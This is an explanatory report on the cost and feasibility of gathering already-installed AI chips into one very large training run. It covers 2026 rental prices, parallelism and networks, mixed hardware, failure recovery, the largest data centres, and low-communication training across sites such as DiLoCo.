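By October the companies had enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected it to do in December. Under the June terms, either side could give 90 days' notice of termination after three months, but now neither can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. Anthropic can therefore count on the chips until at least April 2027, long enough for a 100-day run.

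Computing capacity is expensive at short notice. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute bill, and told investors that this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic did not name the supplier, but SpaceX received about the same amount that quarter from its largest customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic.

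Anthropic announced that Colossus 1 would improve service for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers. The company doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, for most paid plans and removed the lower peak-hour limits for Pro and Max users. Colossus 1 may have helped training indirectly by reducing the load on Anthropic's other chips, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic used it for a large training run.

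### Reclaiming interruptible capacity

A cloud company can take back its spot capacity within minutes under terms its customers have already accepted. The company loses the hourly income, and the customers lose any unsaved work. This is the fastest way to free chips, but it probably frees few of them. According to SemiAnalysis, short-term rentals, which include spot capacity, are often what is left over after longer contracts.

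Outside developers can rent spot capacity too, but losing one group of chips to an interruption can halt a synchronous run. Spot capacity also isn't always cheap. An interruptible H100 can cost less than $2 an hour, according to Narahari (2026) in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, but in the spring customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for each interruptible B200.

### Rents, shortages and usage limits in 2026

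Chip rents normally fall as faster models arrive, but in 2026 they rose. SemiAnalysis reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions at smaller cloud companies stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. These prices cover different kinds of contract, so they do not form a single trend.

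Blackwell chips cost much more. On 28 November 2026, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85. H100 and H200 prices rose that week. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chip models by 17 to 21% from 1 October, according to Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices* (2026). Providers change on-demand rates only occasionally, typically when nearly all their chips are in use.

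More memory raises a chip's rent even when its arithmetic speed stays the same. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, and on 7 September it rented for $4.56 an hour, compared with $3.28 for the H100, according to a Korean news report, 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The extra memory helps mainly with serving, so a developer that needs chips only for training may find H100s better value. SemiAnalysis reports that H100s are the best value for some training work.

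The shortage exists because demand is growing faster than supply, which is limited by a lack of memory and other components. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's chips can serve three to four times as many tokens each year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold. Developers have raised prices and limited usage to close the gap. As long as it persists, every chip moved to training would otherwise serve a paying user.

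### The cost of freeing a million H100e

A run on one million H100e for 100 days at 35% utilisation would perform about 3e27 FLOP, ten times the example run in the opening section. It would use 1 million × 24 hours × 100 days = 2.4 billion H100e-hours. The rent owners would forgo depends on which rental price applies. The B200 rate in the table is the B200 price divided by 2.5, which gives a rate per H100e.

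| Price | Per H100e-hour | Rent forgone in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100, transactions, mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | $6.6 billion |
| H100, median advertised rate, mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | $8.5 billion |
| B200, late November 2026 | $3.81 | $9.1 billion |
| H100 in Amazon's Capacity Blocks, October 2026 | $5.97 | $14.3 billion |

The most realistic range is probably $6.6 billion to $9.1 billion, because large customers seldom pay Amazon's rate for short bookings. Suddenly withdrawing a million H100e, about 3 to 4% of the probable operational stock in September 2026, would push rents up further. If the chips arrived evenly over two months and stood idle until the last one was ready, the wait would add about $2 billion at the lowest price in the table. Owners can avoid most of this added cost by keeping the chips on their existing work until shortly before the training run starts.

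Rent also understates what a developer loses by taking the chips from its own users. At Anthropic's average of $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute, $6.6 billion to $9.1 billion of compute supports about $11 billion to $16 billion of revenue.

Buying a million H100s would cost far more. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists single cards at $25,000 to $35,000, or $25 billion to $35 billion for a million. Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive* lists an eight-card server at $400,000 or more, which brings the total to at least $50 billion. Newer chips are better value. The same million H100e would take 400,000 GB200s, which would cost $13 billion to $17 billion at the $33,000 to $42,000 each that Epoch AI assumed for 2025, not counting servers, buildings and electricity. Prices have probably risen since, because server makers have passed on the cost of scarce memory.

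The rent forgone in 100 days is thus roughly 40 to 70% of the price of enough new chips, which would keep working for years. A developer with steady work for new chips would do better to buy them, if they would arrive in time. Freeing existing chips makes sense when the developer needs them soon or for only one run.

### Idle hours at night and between jobs

Demand for chatbots and coding tools varies over the day. Anthropic set lower usage limits at peak hours, which implies that it had more spare capacity at other times. Developers rarely publish their hourly load, so the amount of spare capacity is unknown.

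Suppose a developer serves its users with a million H100e, and half of them are idle for eight hours each night. The idle chips would provide 4 million H100e-hours a night, equivalent to about 167,000 H100e running around the clock. Over 100 days at 35% utilisation, that would amount to about 5e26 FLOP, more than the example run in the opening section. Switching between serving and training would take up some of this time, an eighth of it if the switch took half an hour at each end of the night.

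The number of chips actually available is probably much smaller. Users in other time zones keep chips busy for part of the night, and developers can use the remaining hours for research experiments or customers' non-urgent requests. The free chips would also have to be in the same places every night, with networks fast enough for training, but a company that serves users from many regions has quiet hours at different times in different places.

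Gaps between jobs are even harder to use. A customer with a take-or-pay contract may leave chips idle while still paying for them, and neither the customer nor the owner has to disclose that they are idle. When rents are high, both have a reason to fill these gaps, for example by subletting. Udinmwen reports that Musk warned SpaceX's engineers they could be fired for "wasting GPUs". The remaining gaps are short and scattered, whereas a synchronous run needs tens of thousands of chips at once for months. Idle chips can provide extra computing for work that is easy to stop and restart, but a large synchronous run has to take most of its chips from work that someone is paying for.

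## Joining chips within one site: networks, mixed hardware and failures

To use chips freed at one site for a large synchronous run, the developer still has to split the model across them, and how it does so determines how fast the links between the chips must be. The chips may also differ in type, and in a large enough cluster some fail every day.

### How developers divide a model

Developers usually combine several ways of dividing the work, which Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *H2*, and *G-Core* (2025) define in similar terms.

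In data parallelism, groups of chips train copies of the model on different parts of the batch. After each step, the groups add together their gradients, the numbers that give the direction and size of each parameter's adjustment.

In tensor parallelism, several chips split each layer's matrices. Each chip multiplies its part, and the chips then combine their partial results. They do this twice per layer in the forward pass.

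Pipeline parallelism places a model's successive layers on different chips. Each chip passes only the output of its last layer to the next chip. The last chips sit idle until the first text reaches them, so developers split the text into many small portions and send them through one after another.

Mixture-of-experts models have layers that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips, so in every such layer, the data for each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back.

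A worked example shows how much these exchanges differ. Tang and colleagues trained a model with 100 billion parameters and 96 layers, which represents each token as 8,192 numbers. Suppose a developer trains this model on 1,024 H100s, splitting every layer across the eight GPUs of a server and spreading the layers over eight servers, 12 to each. One copy of the model then occupies 64 GPUs, so there are 16 copies. If each copy processes 128 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step, the whole batch is 8.4 million tokens. At 450 teraFLOP/s per GPU, a step takes about 11 seconds.

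The table assumes two bytes per number and a network connection of 50 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for each GPU, a common speed for H100 clusters. The tensor and pipeline rows describe the forward pass, and the backward pass adds similar exchanges.

| Form | Data sent | How often | Time at 50 GB/s | Arithmetic between exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 117 MB per GPU | twice per layer, for each sequence | 4.7 ms for both | 2.4 ms |
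| Pipeline | 67 MB | every 12 layers, for each sequence | 1.3 ms | 28 ms |
| Data | 5.9 GB per GPU | once per step | 0.12 s | 11 s |

At this speed, the tensor exchanges would take twice as long as the arithmetic. Tensor parallelism therefore needs the faster links inside a server. Nvidia's NVLink carries 450 GB/s in each direction between H100s, which cuts the exchange time from 4.7 milliseconds to about 0.5. The other two forms of parallelism work well on the slower network, and the training software can send most of the gradients while the backward pass is still running.

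Pipeline parallelism leaves chips idle while the pipeline fills and empties in each step. With eight stages, the chips are idle for about 5% of the step if each copy of the model processes 128 sequences, and 30% if it processes only 16. A developer that adds chips by adding copies has to enlarge the batch or give each copy fewer sequences. Beyond some point, the extra text in a larger batch improves the model very little.

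Expert parallelism is harder to place because any chip may have to send data to any other. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives two layouts for training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, with Nvidia's software. Both spread the experts over 64 GPUs. The 64 GB200s fit inside one rack with fast links. The 64 H100s occupy eight servers, so tokens have to cross the slower network between them, and the software hides part of the delay by computing while the data moves. The GB200s reached 1,048 teraFLOP/s each and the H100s 368, a ratio of 2.8. This is a little more than the 2.5 that their arithmetic speeds would suggest, although differences in software and number format also affect it.

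Much larger runs follow the same principle. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Meta on about 98,000 H100s in four buildings. Meta's engineers split the GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192, each holding one copy of a model with several trillion parameters. They kept each group within one building, so that only gradients crossed between buildings. If the model had three trillion parameters, each GPU would hold about 730 megabytes of gradients and need roughly 0.03 seconds to exchange them at the speed Meta measured, while a whole training step took about 20 seconds.

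### Fast links and the network between them

A site built for training has two levels of network for its accelerators. The first connects a limited number of chips very closely, such as the eight GPUs in a typical H100 server or the 72 in a Blackwell rack. Nvidia's current generation can connect at most 576 GPUs with NVLink, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*.

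Google's fast networks are much larger. Each rack holds 64 TPUs in a four-by-four-by-four grid, with each chip linked to six neighbours (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025, *TPUv7*). Optical switches, which redirect beams of light between fibres, join up to 144 racks into a pod of 9,216 chips, but Google offered customers slices of at most 2,048. Larger slices are harder to keep available because a fault is more likely to interrupt them.

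The second level, often called the scale-out or back-end network, connects these servers, racks or pods to each other. Its speed depends on how many switches and cables the owner pays for. In Meta's design, the delay between GPUs in different racks of the same zone is seven times the delay within a rack. Between zones it is 15 times the delay within a rack, and between buildings 30 times. The GPUs could together send 2.8 times as much traffic as the links between zones can carry. *Meta's H100 clusters*, by Lockwood, describes a higher ratio of 7 to 1 in Meta's 2023 clusters, between groups of 3,072 GPUs that were connected at full speed within each group.

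Google's newest network, Virgo, can link 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one fabric without a network bottleneck, according to Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric*. At 8 bits, a TPU 8t is about 3.2 times as fast as an H100, so a full Virgo fabric would hold about 430,000 H100e.

### Chips without a training network

A company that installs GPUs to serve models, or rents them out a few servers at a time, has little reason to buy enough switches for 100,000 of them to exchange gradients at full speed. Owners seldom publish their network layouts, so nobody outside the companies knows what share of installed chips are on networks suitable for a large run.

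Some signs suggest that the share is well below 100%. ServeTheHome reports from the Hot Chips 2026 conference that earlier TPU generations used Google's general data centre network and that the 8t is the first with a dedicated one. Google still trained its Gemini models on older TPUs, but Siman-Tov and Singh write that general-purpose networks are reaching their limits, partly because training produces traffic in sudden, simultaneous bursts.

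Google's eighth-generation TPU also comes in two versions. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the 8t as designed for pretraining, with pods of 9,600 chips, and the 8i as designed for serving and reinforcement learning, with pods of at most 1,152. The 8i's links form a different pattern, which suits expert parallelism. In a group of 1,024 chips, data needs at most seven hops between any two chips, compared with 16 in the older grid. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, says both versions can run various workloads, but a developer that pooled 8i chips for pretraining would still have to divide the model across much smaller groups of chips than with the 8t.

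When the second network is missing or too slow, the owner has to refit the site. Meta emptied five working data centres in one location and turned them into a single cluster of 129,000 H100s for language models within months (Meta, 2025). Its workers moved thousands of racks, and Meta vice-president Yee Jiun Song said it was "extremely expensive to take down data centers that are in production" (quoted in Oladimeji, 2025, *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers*). According to the software company VAST Data, Meta also rebuilt the networks between the buildings, redesigned loading areas and built robots to move the racks.

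Halls that already hold accelerators would need less work than this, because their power and cooling are in place. Engineers would still have to install switches and lay fibre between racks, probably while many of the chips sat idle. At the rents given earlier, leaving a million H100e idle for a month would cost about $2 billion.

Moving the chips to a better-connected building can be even harder. A set of 72 Blackwell GPUs draws about 140 kilowatts. Meta's older buildings have no liquid cooling, so the company had to place four racks of cooling equipment beside every two racks of GPUs.

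### Combining different chips

A pool of installed chips is likely to contain several generations and perhaps several makes. In synchronous training, if all chips receive equal shares of the work, the faster ones must wait for the slowest. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 had about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells. Three Hoppers and two Blackwells have a combined speed of 8 H100e. With equal shares, each Blackwell would do only as much work as a Hopper, so the five chips would deliver 5 H100e, or 63% of their capacity.

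Developers can avoid most of this loss by giving faster chips more of the work. With data parallelism, a group of Blackwells can process 2.5 times as many sequences per step as an equal number of Hoppers. With pipeline parallelism, faster chips can take more layers. Guo (2025) argues in *Zorse* that efficient training on mixed GPUs needs both methods, including pipelines whose stages differ in size. On 1,408 chips of two types, Tang and colleagues found that each step took 26% longer when they replaced their uneven pipeline with a uniform one.

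Differences in memory complicate the division, because the fastest chip may not have room for the largest share. One chip that Tang and colleagues tested had more than 1.5 times the peak speed of an Nvidia A100 but only 32 gigabytes of memory. Used on its own, it had to keep part of its data in the server's main memory, and it trained the model more slowly than a chip with 96 gigabytes and less than two-thirds of its peak speed. In the mixed cluster, the researchers put chips with more memory at the start of the pipeline, where more intermediate results accumulate, and faster chips with less memory towards the end.

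Chips also differ in the number formats they support. The two DeepSeek-V3 layouts described above use different 8-bit formats on the H100 and the GB200, and A100s have to train at 16 bits. A developer can use 16 bits everywhere, but the newer chips then lose half their peak speed. Even in the same format, two makers' chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of four chip types and compared its error with the error on an A100. The average differences ranged from 0.4% to 1.2%, within the researchers' 1.5% limit. A frontier run takes many thousands of steps, so this test is too short to rule out problems later.

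Vendor software is often the largest obstacle. Each maker supplies its own library for exchanging data between chips, and these libraries do not normally work together. *HetCCL* (2026) describes existing workarounds as a trade-off between speed and compatibility. The simplest method copies data from one chip into its server's main memory, sends it to the other server and copies it into the other chip. A direct transfer between the chips is faster but needs new software for each pair of makers. Tang and colleagues found that a step took 10% longer when data went through main memory than when it was transferred directly.

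The best published results are encouraging, though the clusters are small by frontier standards:

| Source | Chips | Model | Speed achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 768 of three types | 100 billion parameters | 109%, or 90% without enlarging the batch |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,024 of four types | 100 billion parameters | 104%, or 77% without enlarging the batch |
| *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* | AMD and Nvidia GPUs | 7 to 8 billion parameters | up to 98% |

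Tang and colleagues define 100% as the sum of the speeds that the chip types achieved separately. The mixed cluster could exceed 100% because some types had too little memory to perform well on their own, so a pool of well-balanced chips would gain less. The lower figures matter more for a frontier run that has already reached its largest useful batch. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) instead compares its mixed cluster with an all-Nvidia one, and its models are small enough to need little communication.

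Tang and colleagues used up to 2,432 chips, about a fortieth of the number in Meta's test. *Tangram* (2026) extends the work to clusters with up to five types of Nvidia GPU, rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and describes an attempt to reuse existing planning software for uniform clusters. None of these experiments joined Nvidia GPUs to TPUs or Trainium chips, which together make up much of the stock. Anthropic trained its Opus 4.5 model on several types of hardware, including TPUs, according to Patel and colleagues, but it may have used them for different stages rather than in one synchronous run.

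Operators have practical reasons to limit how many types of hardware they use. Meta deploys five or six types a year and reports that the variety makes workloads hard to move and leaves machines underused. A developer with a mixed pool would probably run each copy of the model on identical chips and pass only gradients between different types. That would keep the heaviest traffic on matching hardware and limit the new software to one kind of exchange.

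### Why large runs fail so often

In a synchronous run, one broken part can stop every chip. TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* quotes Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, as saying of the company's largest systems that "if any one chip fails, computation stops". By contrast, when a chip fails while serving a model, the operator can send the request to another machine.

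If parts fail independently, the average time between failures equals the average life of one part divided by the number of parts. In an example from *MCCL* (2026), a cluster has 100,000 network links that each last five years on average, so a link fails about every 26 minutes.

Measured rates have the same order of magnitude. Meta's Llama 3 run in 2024 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours, as *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) recounts. Salpekar and colleagues report that a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a rate roughly 40% lower than Llama 3's 3.8. The newer job still stopped about every two and a half hours because it used about twice as many servers.

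At 100,000 GPUs, Meta found a failure every 18 minutes. At the smaller job's failure rate per server, there would have been one every 50 minutes, so individual servers may fail more often in larger jobs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a separate estimate of one failure every 30 minutes at this size.

Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job. The most common source was the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, at 23%, followed by devices on the servers' internal connections, at 18%. Only 5% came from network switches and cables.

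Some faults do not stop the run and are harder to find. *MCCL* cites measurements in which slowdowns caused by network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. A faulty chip can also produce wrong numbers without any error message. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it was training Gemini. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to seven servers, but some of the investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

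Chips taken from serving may have hidden faults of this kind. *LLM-PRISM* notes that heavy training can expose defects that factory tests miss, so a developer should ideally test pooled chips under a training load first. On the other hand, installed chips have already been through their first months of use. Lockwood (2026), who used to work on training clusters at Microsoft, says in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that frontier runs often relied on the first chips off the production line, whose faults nobody had seen before, and that these runs needed specialists on duty around the clock.

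### Checkpoints and spare machines

Developers limit the training lost to failures by regularly saving a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters and the other data needed to continue training. After a failure, they replace the broken machine, load the last checkpoint and repeat the lost steps. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a failure erases 15 minutes of training on average, and restarting takes additional time. More frequent checkpoints reduce the loss, but *FFTrainer* (2025) points out that checkpoints are very large and that the network to the storage system is often slower than the one used for training.

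Spare machines make the restart faster. Without them, Meta needed up to five minutes to obtain a replacement from its internal cloud. Smaller developers use the same methods. The American company Arcee kept spare servers ready while training Trinity Large on 2,048 Nvidia B300s. Its software also raised an alarm if no training step finished within three minutes (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026).

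These methods work well up to tens of thousands of chips. Meta's 32,000-GPU job spent 95 to 97% of its time on useful training, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* gives 97% for a three-month run by the Chinese company ByteDance on 9,600 GPUs. Google is aiming for more than 97% with its TPU 8t.

Restarts are both more frequent and slower at 100,000 GPUs. Meta's software took 17 seconds to re-establish the connections between 16,000 GPUs, and about 200 seconds for 98,000. A complete restart took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that left as little as eight minutes in every 18, or 44%, for training. This figure includes the time the chips spent repeating steps.

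Meta's solution was to let the other copies of the model continue when one fails. If a GPU breaks, the software removes the 8,192 GPUs of its copy from the run, and the other 11 copies carry on with slightly less data per step. The repaired copy then fetches the current parameters from a healthy one and rejoins. Salpekar and colleagues assume that all the chips stop for three minutes per failure and that 11 of the 12 copies work for another seven:

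(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The 80% figure seems to depend on two software fixes that Meta had not yet tested at full size. In the test, the failure stopped all chips for about three minutes, and the copy's return added roughly 100 seconds. With those delays, the same calculation gives about 72%.

Leaving out a copy for a while could in principle harm the model. Meta tested this on 256 H100s by training models with three billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens of text, and found no lasting difference in quality. Meta could not afford to repeat the comparison at full scale.

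### How much of the chips' speed a run uses

Published utilisation figures usually describe a run while it is working normally. ByteDance reached 55% with a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs. Meta's 98,000 H100s each performed about 450 teraFLOP/s, or 45% of their 16-bit peak. In the DeepSeek-V3 layouts, the H100s reached 37% of their 16-bit peak and the GB200s about 42%, even though they did much of their arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high. Patel and colleagues suggest 30% as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia GPUs and think a skilled developer could reach 40% on TPUs.

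Lost time reduces these figures further. At 45% utilisation and 80% effective time, Meta's cluster would average 36% of its peak over a whole run, close to the 35% assumed in the examples so far. At 72% effective time it would average about 33%, and with ordinary synchronous restarts only about 20%. A pool of mixed chips running at 77 to 90% of their separate speeds would average 28 to 32%, even with Meta's recovery method. A large pooled run therefore needs uniform chips, a good network and software that can continue after a failure to reach 35%.

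### The largest sites

A run confined to one site is limited to the chips at that site. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to track 99 large AI data centres. The table gives its estimates for the five with the most computing power in late November 2026. Power here covers the computing hardware but not the cooling.

| Site | Owner | H100e | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
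| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle (Project Rainier) | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

Most individual figures are fairly rough. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It also finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when SpaceXAI launched Colossus 1.

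Colossus 2 holds only about 4 to 6% of the chips that were probably in operation worldwide in September 2026. The 94 sites that Epoch AI tracks outside the top five average about 120 megawatts of power capacity. If they contained only GB200s, they would average roughly 140,000 H100e each, but many have older chips that do less computation with the same power.

The number of chips at a site is also only an upper limit on the size of a run there. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one site, whether or not a network joins them. Several users may share the chips, as SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor do at Colossus 2. Meta's test with 98,000 H100s used about an eighth as much computing power as Prometheus now has. But larger runs may well be possible where the owner planned for them. According to Lockwood, Microsoft designed its Fairwater sites to connect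 hundreds of thousands of GPUs in one network for synchronous training.

Lockwood doubts that developers still need such sites. In a few dozen recent training runs for which he had data, developers mostly trained medium-sized models for hours or days on medium-sized clusters. He now works for VAST Data, and his sample may not include frontier developers' largest runs.

A run on a million H100e, the size costed in the previous section, would fit only at Colossus 2 or Abilene. At Abilene it would use almost every chip, leaving hardly any spares. Anyone who wants to pool more than that, or who cannot get the whole of either site, has to connect chips across sites.

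## Joining chips across several data centres

Installed chips already have buildings, cooling and a power connection, so linking them where they stand needs only fibre and network equipment. Moving them to one place would require new buildings, new cooling and a new power connection. At the power figures given earlier, a million H100e draw about 0.8 gigawatts if they are all GB200s and 1.45 gigawatts if they are all H100s, not counting cooling. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a request to connect 200 megawatts or more to the American grid takes over 55 months to process.

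Power is also a reason to spread out new data centres. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that supplying five gigawatts in one place in the United States is hard, and that spreading the load over several counties or states makes it easier. Even the highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. Utilities may also prefer several smaller customers, because one that went bankrupt would be easier to replace.

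### Synchronous training between sites

Data parallelism is the simplest way to divide a synchronous run between sites. Each site holds at least one full copy of the model, so only gradients travel between sites. The sites can differ in size. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) suggests that a campus with 75,000 GPUs could process about 75% as much text per step as one with 100,000.

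Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion parameters at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Each site has 100,000 H100e working at 35% utilisation. Together they process 60 million tokens per step, close to the largest batch DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Each step then involves:

- Arithmetic: 6 × 1e12 parameters × 6e7 tokens = 3.6e20 FLOP, which takes 5.1 seconds at 7e19 FLOP/s
- Data: 1e12 gradients × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, in each direction
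- Light delay: 1,000 km × 5 microseconds per km = 5 milliseconds

The table shows how much of the time the chips would sit idle if the exchange began only after the arithmetic finished. The last column is for a mixture-of-experts model that uses a tenth of its parameters for each token. Its arithmetic takes only 0.5 seconds, but the sites still have to exchange gradients for all one trillion parameters.

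| Link capacity | Transfer time | Idle share, all parameters active | Idle share, a tenth active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s (one wavelength of light) | 40 s | 89% | 99% |
| 25.6 Tbit/s (64 wavelengths on one fibre pair) | 0.63 s | 11% | 55% |
| 1 Pbit/s (about 40 such pairs) | 0.016 s | 0.4% | 4% |

Patel and colleagues considered a petabit per second (Pbit/s), or a million gigabits per second, a reasonable capacity between regions in the near future. Digging the trench accounts for most of the cost of a land cable, so companies tend to lay hundreds or thousands of fibre pairs at once, and most American cities have plenty of unused fibre. Long routes need an amplifier every 60 to 100 kilometres.

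The distance between data centres matters less than the capacity of the links between them, though Patel and colleagues expect the speed of light to become the main limit in the long term. They calculate a round trip of 43 milliseconds between the east and west coasts of the United States. That delay would rule out tensor parallelism, in which chips exchange results every few milliseconds, but it would add less than 1% to a five-second training step if the sites exchanged gradients only once per step.

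### Overlap, compression and larger batches

The backward pass produces the gradients of the last layers first, so the software can send them while it computes the rest. This pass takes about two-thirds of a step. If all parameters are active, it lasts 3.4 seconds, so nearly all of the 0.63-second transfer over one fibre pair can take place during it. In the mixture-of-experts model, the pass lasts only 0.34 seconds, and sending gradients during it reduces the share of time the chips are idle from 55% to about 36%.

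Compression can remove most of the rest. If each site sends 4 bits per gradient instead of 16, the transfer takes 0.16 seconds and fits inside even the shorter backward pass. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) cites several earlier methods that round gradients this coarsely and still train successfully.

A larger batch gives the chips more arithmetic to do between exchanges. It also gives a more accurate estimate of the direction in which to adjust the parameters, but the extra accuracy helps very little beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size. Bergsma and colleagues found in 2025 that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. Extrapolating from their result, Epoch AI estimates a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens.

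The two example sites would process 100 trillion tokens in 100 days if all parameters were active. The same rule gives a critical batch size of about 250 million tokens for that run. At that batch size, each step would take 21 seconds, and one fibre pair would leave the chips idle for only 3% of the time even if communication and computation did not overlap. But with ten times as many chips and the same batch size, each step would take 2.1 seconds, and the sites would need about ten times the capacity between them to keep the idle share the same.

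### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Low-communication training lets the copies of a model drift apart for a while before the sites combine them. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known method, whose name is short for Distributed Low-Communication. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same shared model and trains its own copy for H ordinary steps, called inner steps, on its own part of the data.
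2. Each site subtracts its copy's parameters from those of the shared model, and the sites average these differences.
3. The software treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to adjust the shared model. This outer update includes momentum, meaning that it carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds.
4. Every site receives the new shared model and starts the next round.

In symbols:

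**average difference = mean of (old shared parameters − each copy's parameters after H steps)**

**new shared parameters = old shared parameters − outer learning rate × average difference (with momentum)**

Compared with synchronous training that sends 16-bit gradients after every step, the total traffic falls by this factor:

**cut in traffic = H × 16 / bits per value**

With H = 500 and 16 bits per value, the traffic falls 500-fold. In the example with all parameters active, the two sites would exchange data for 40 seconds every 43 minutes over the 400 Gbit/s link. The chips would be idle for 1.5% of the time instead of 89%.

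Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on models with 60 to 400 million parameters. They trained the main model, which had 150 million, in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps and then with eight copies for another 64,000. It reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for synchronous training with the same amount of computing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. An independent replication, *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), found almost the same perplexity with DiLoCo (13.73) as without it (13.68).

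Longer rounds make the model somewhat worse. In the 2023 experiments, perplexity was 2.9% higher when the copies exchanged results every 1,000 steps than when they did so every 50.

### Results with larger models

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how the effect of DiLoCo changes with model size. They tuned the training settings for models of up to 2.4 billion parameters and used the trends to choose settings for two larger ones. The copies exchanged results every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher or lower the final loss (prediction error) was with DiLoCo than with ordinary data parallelism.

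| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

A small difference in loss can represent a lot of computing. On the trend that Charles and colleagues fitted for ordinary training, using about 20% less computing raises the loss by 1.1%, and using about 6% less raises it by 0.3%. At 2.4 billion parameters, therefore, training with eight copies wasted roughly a fifth of the chips' work.

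The penalty shrinks as models grow, but perhaps not as fast as the fitted trends predict. Under those trends, training with four copies should have reached a lower loss than ordinary training before models grew to 10 billion parameters, yet at that size its loss was still 0.3% higher. The researchers did not tune the settings of the 10-billion-parameter model directly, which may explain part of the gap.

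DiLoCo also makes larger batches useful. According to fitted trends, the best batch size at 10 billion parameters is about three times as large with two model copies as with ordinary training, and nearly five times as large with four. This would let a developer use more chips before reaching the batch-size limit.

Charles and colleagues also simulated the network needs of much larger models. Ordinary training of Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, would need 324 Gbit/s between sites to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. DiLoCo, exchanging every 100 steps, would need 34 Gbit/s. The traffic falls a hundredfold but the required capacity only about tenfold, because the sites send the whole model at once and the chips wait for it.

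### Later versions of DiLoCo

In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), Douillard, Donchev and colleagues removed most of that waiting. They divided the model into fragments and sent them at different times, using 4 bits per value, while the chips continued training. With an exchange every 100 steps, this cuts total traffic 400-fold compared with sending 16-bit gradients at every step. In their simulation, a model with 100 billion parameters needed at most about 5 Gbit/s between sites to keep its chips computing 95% of the time, compared with 300 Gbit/s for ordinary training. In real runs with two copies of the model and up to 4 billion parameters, quality was similar to that of ordinary training.

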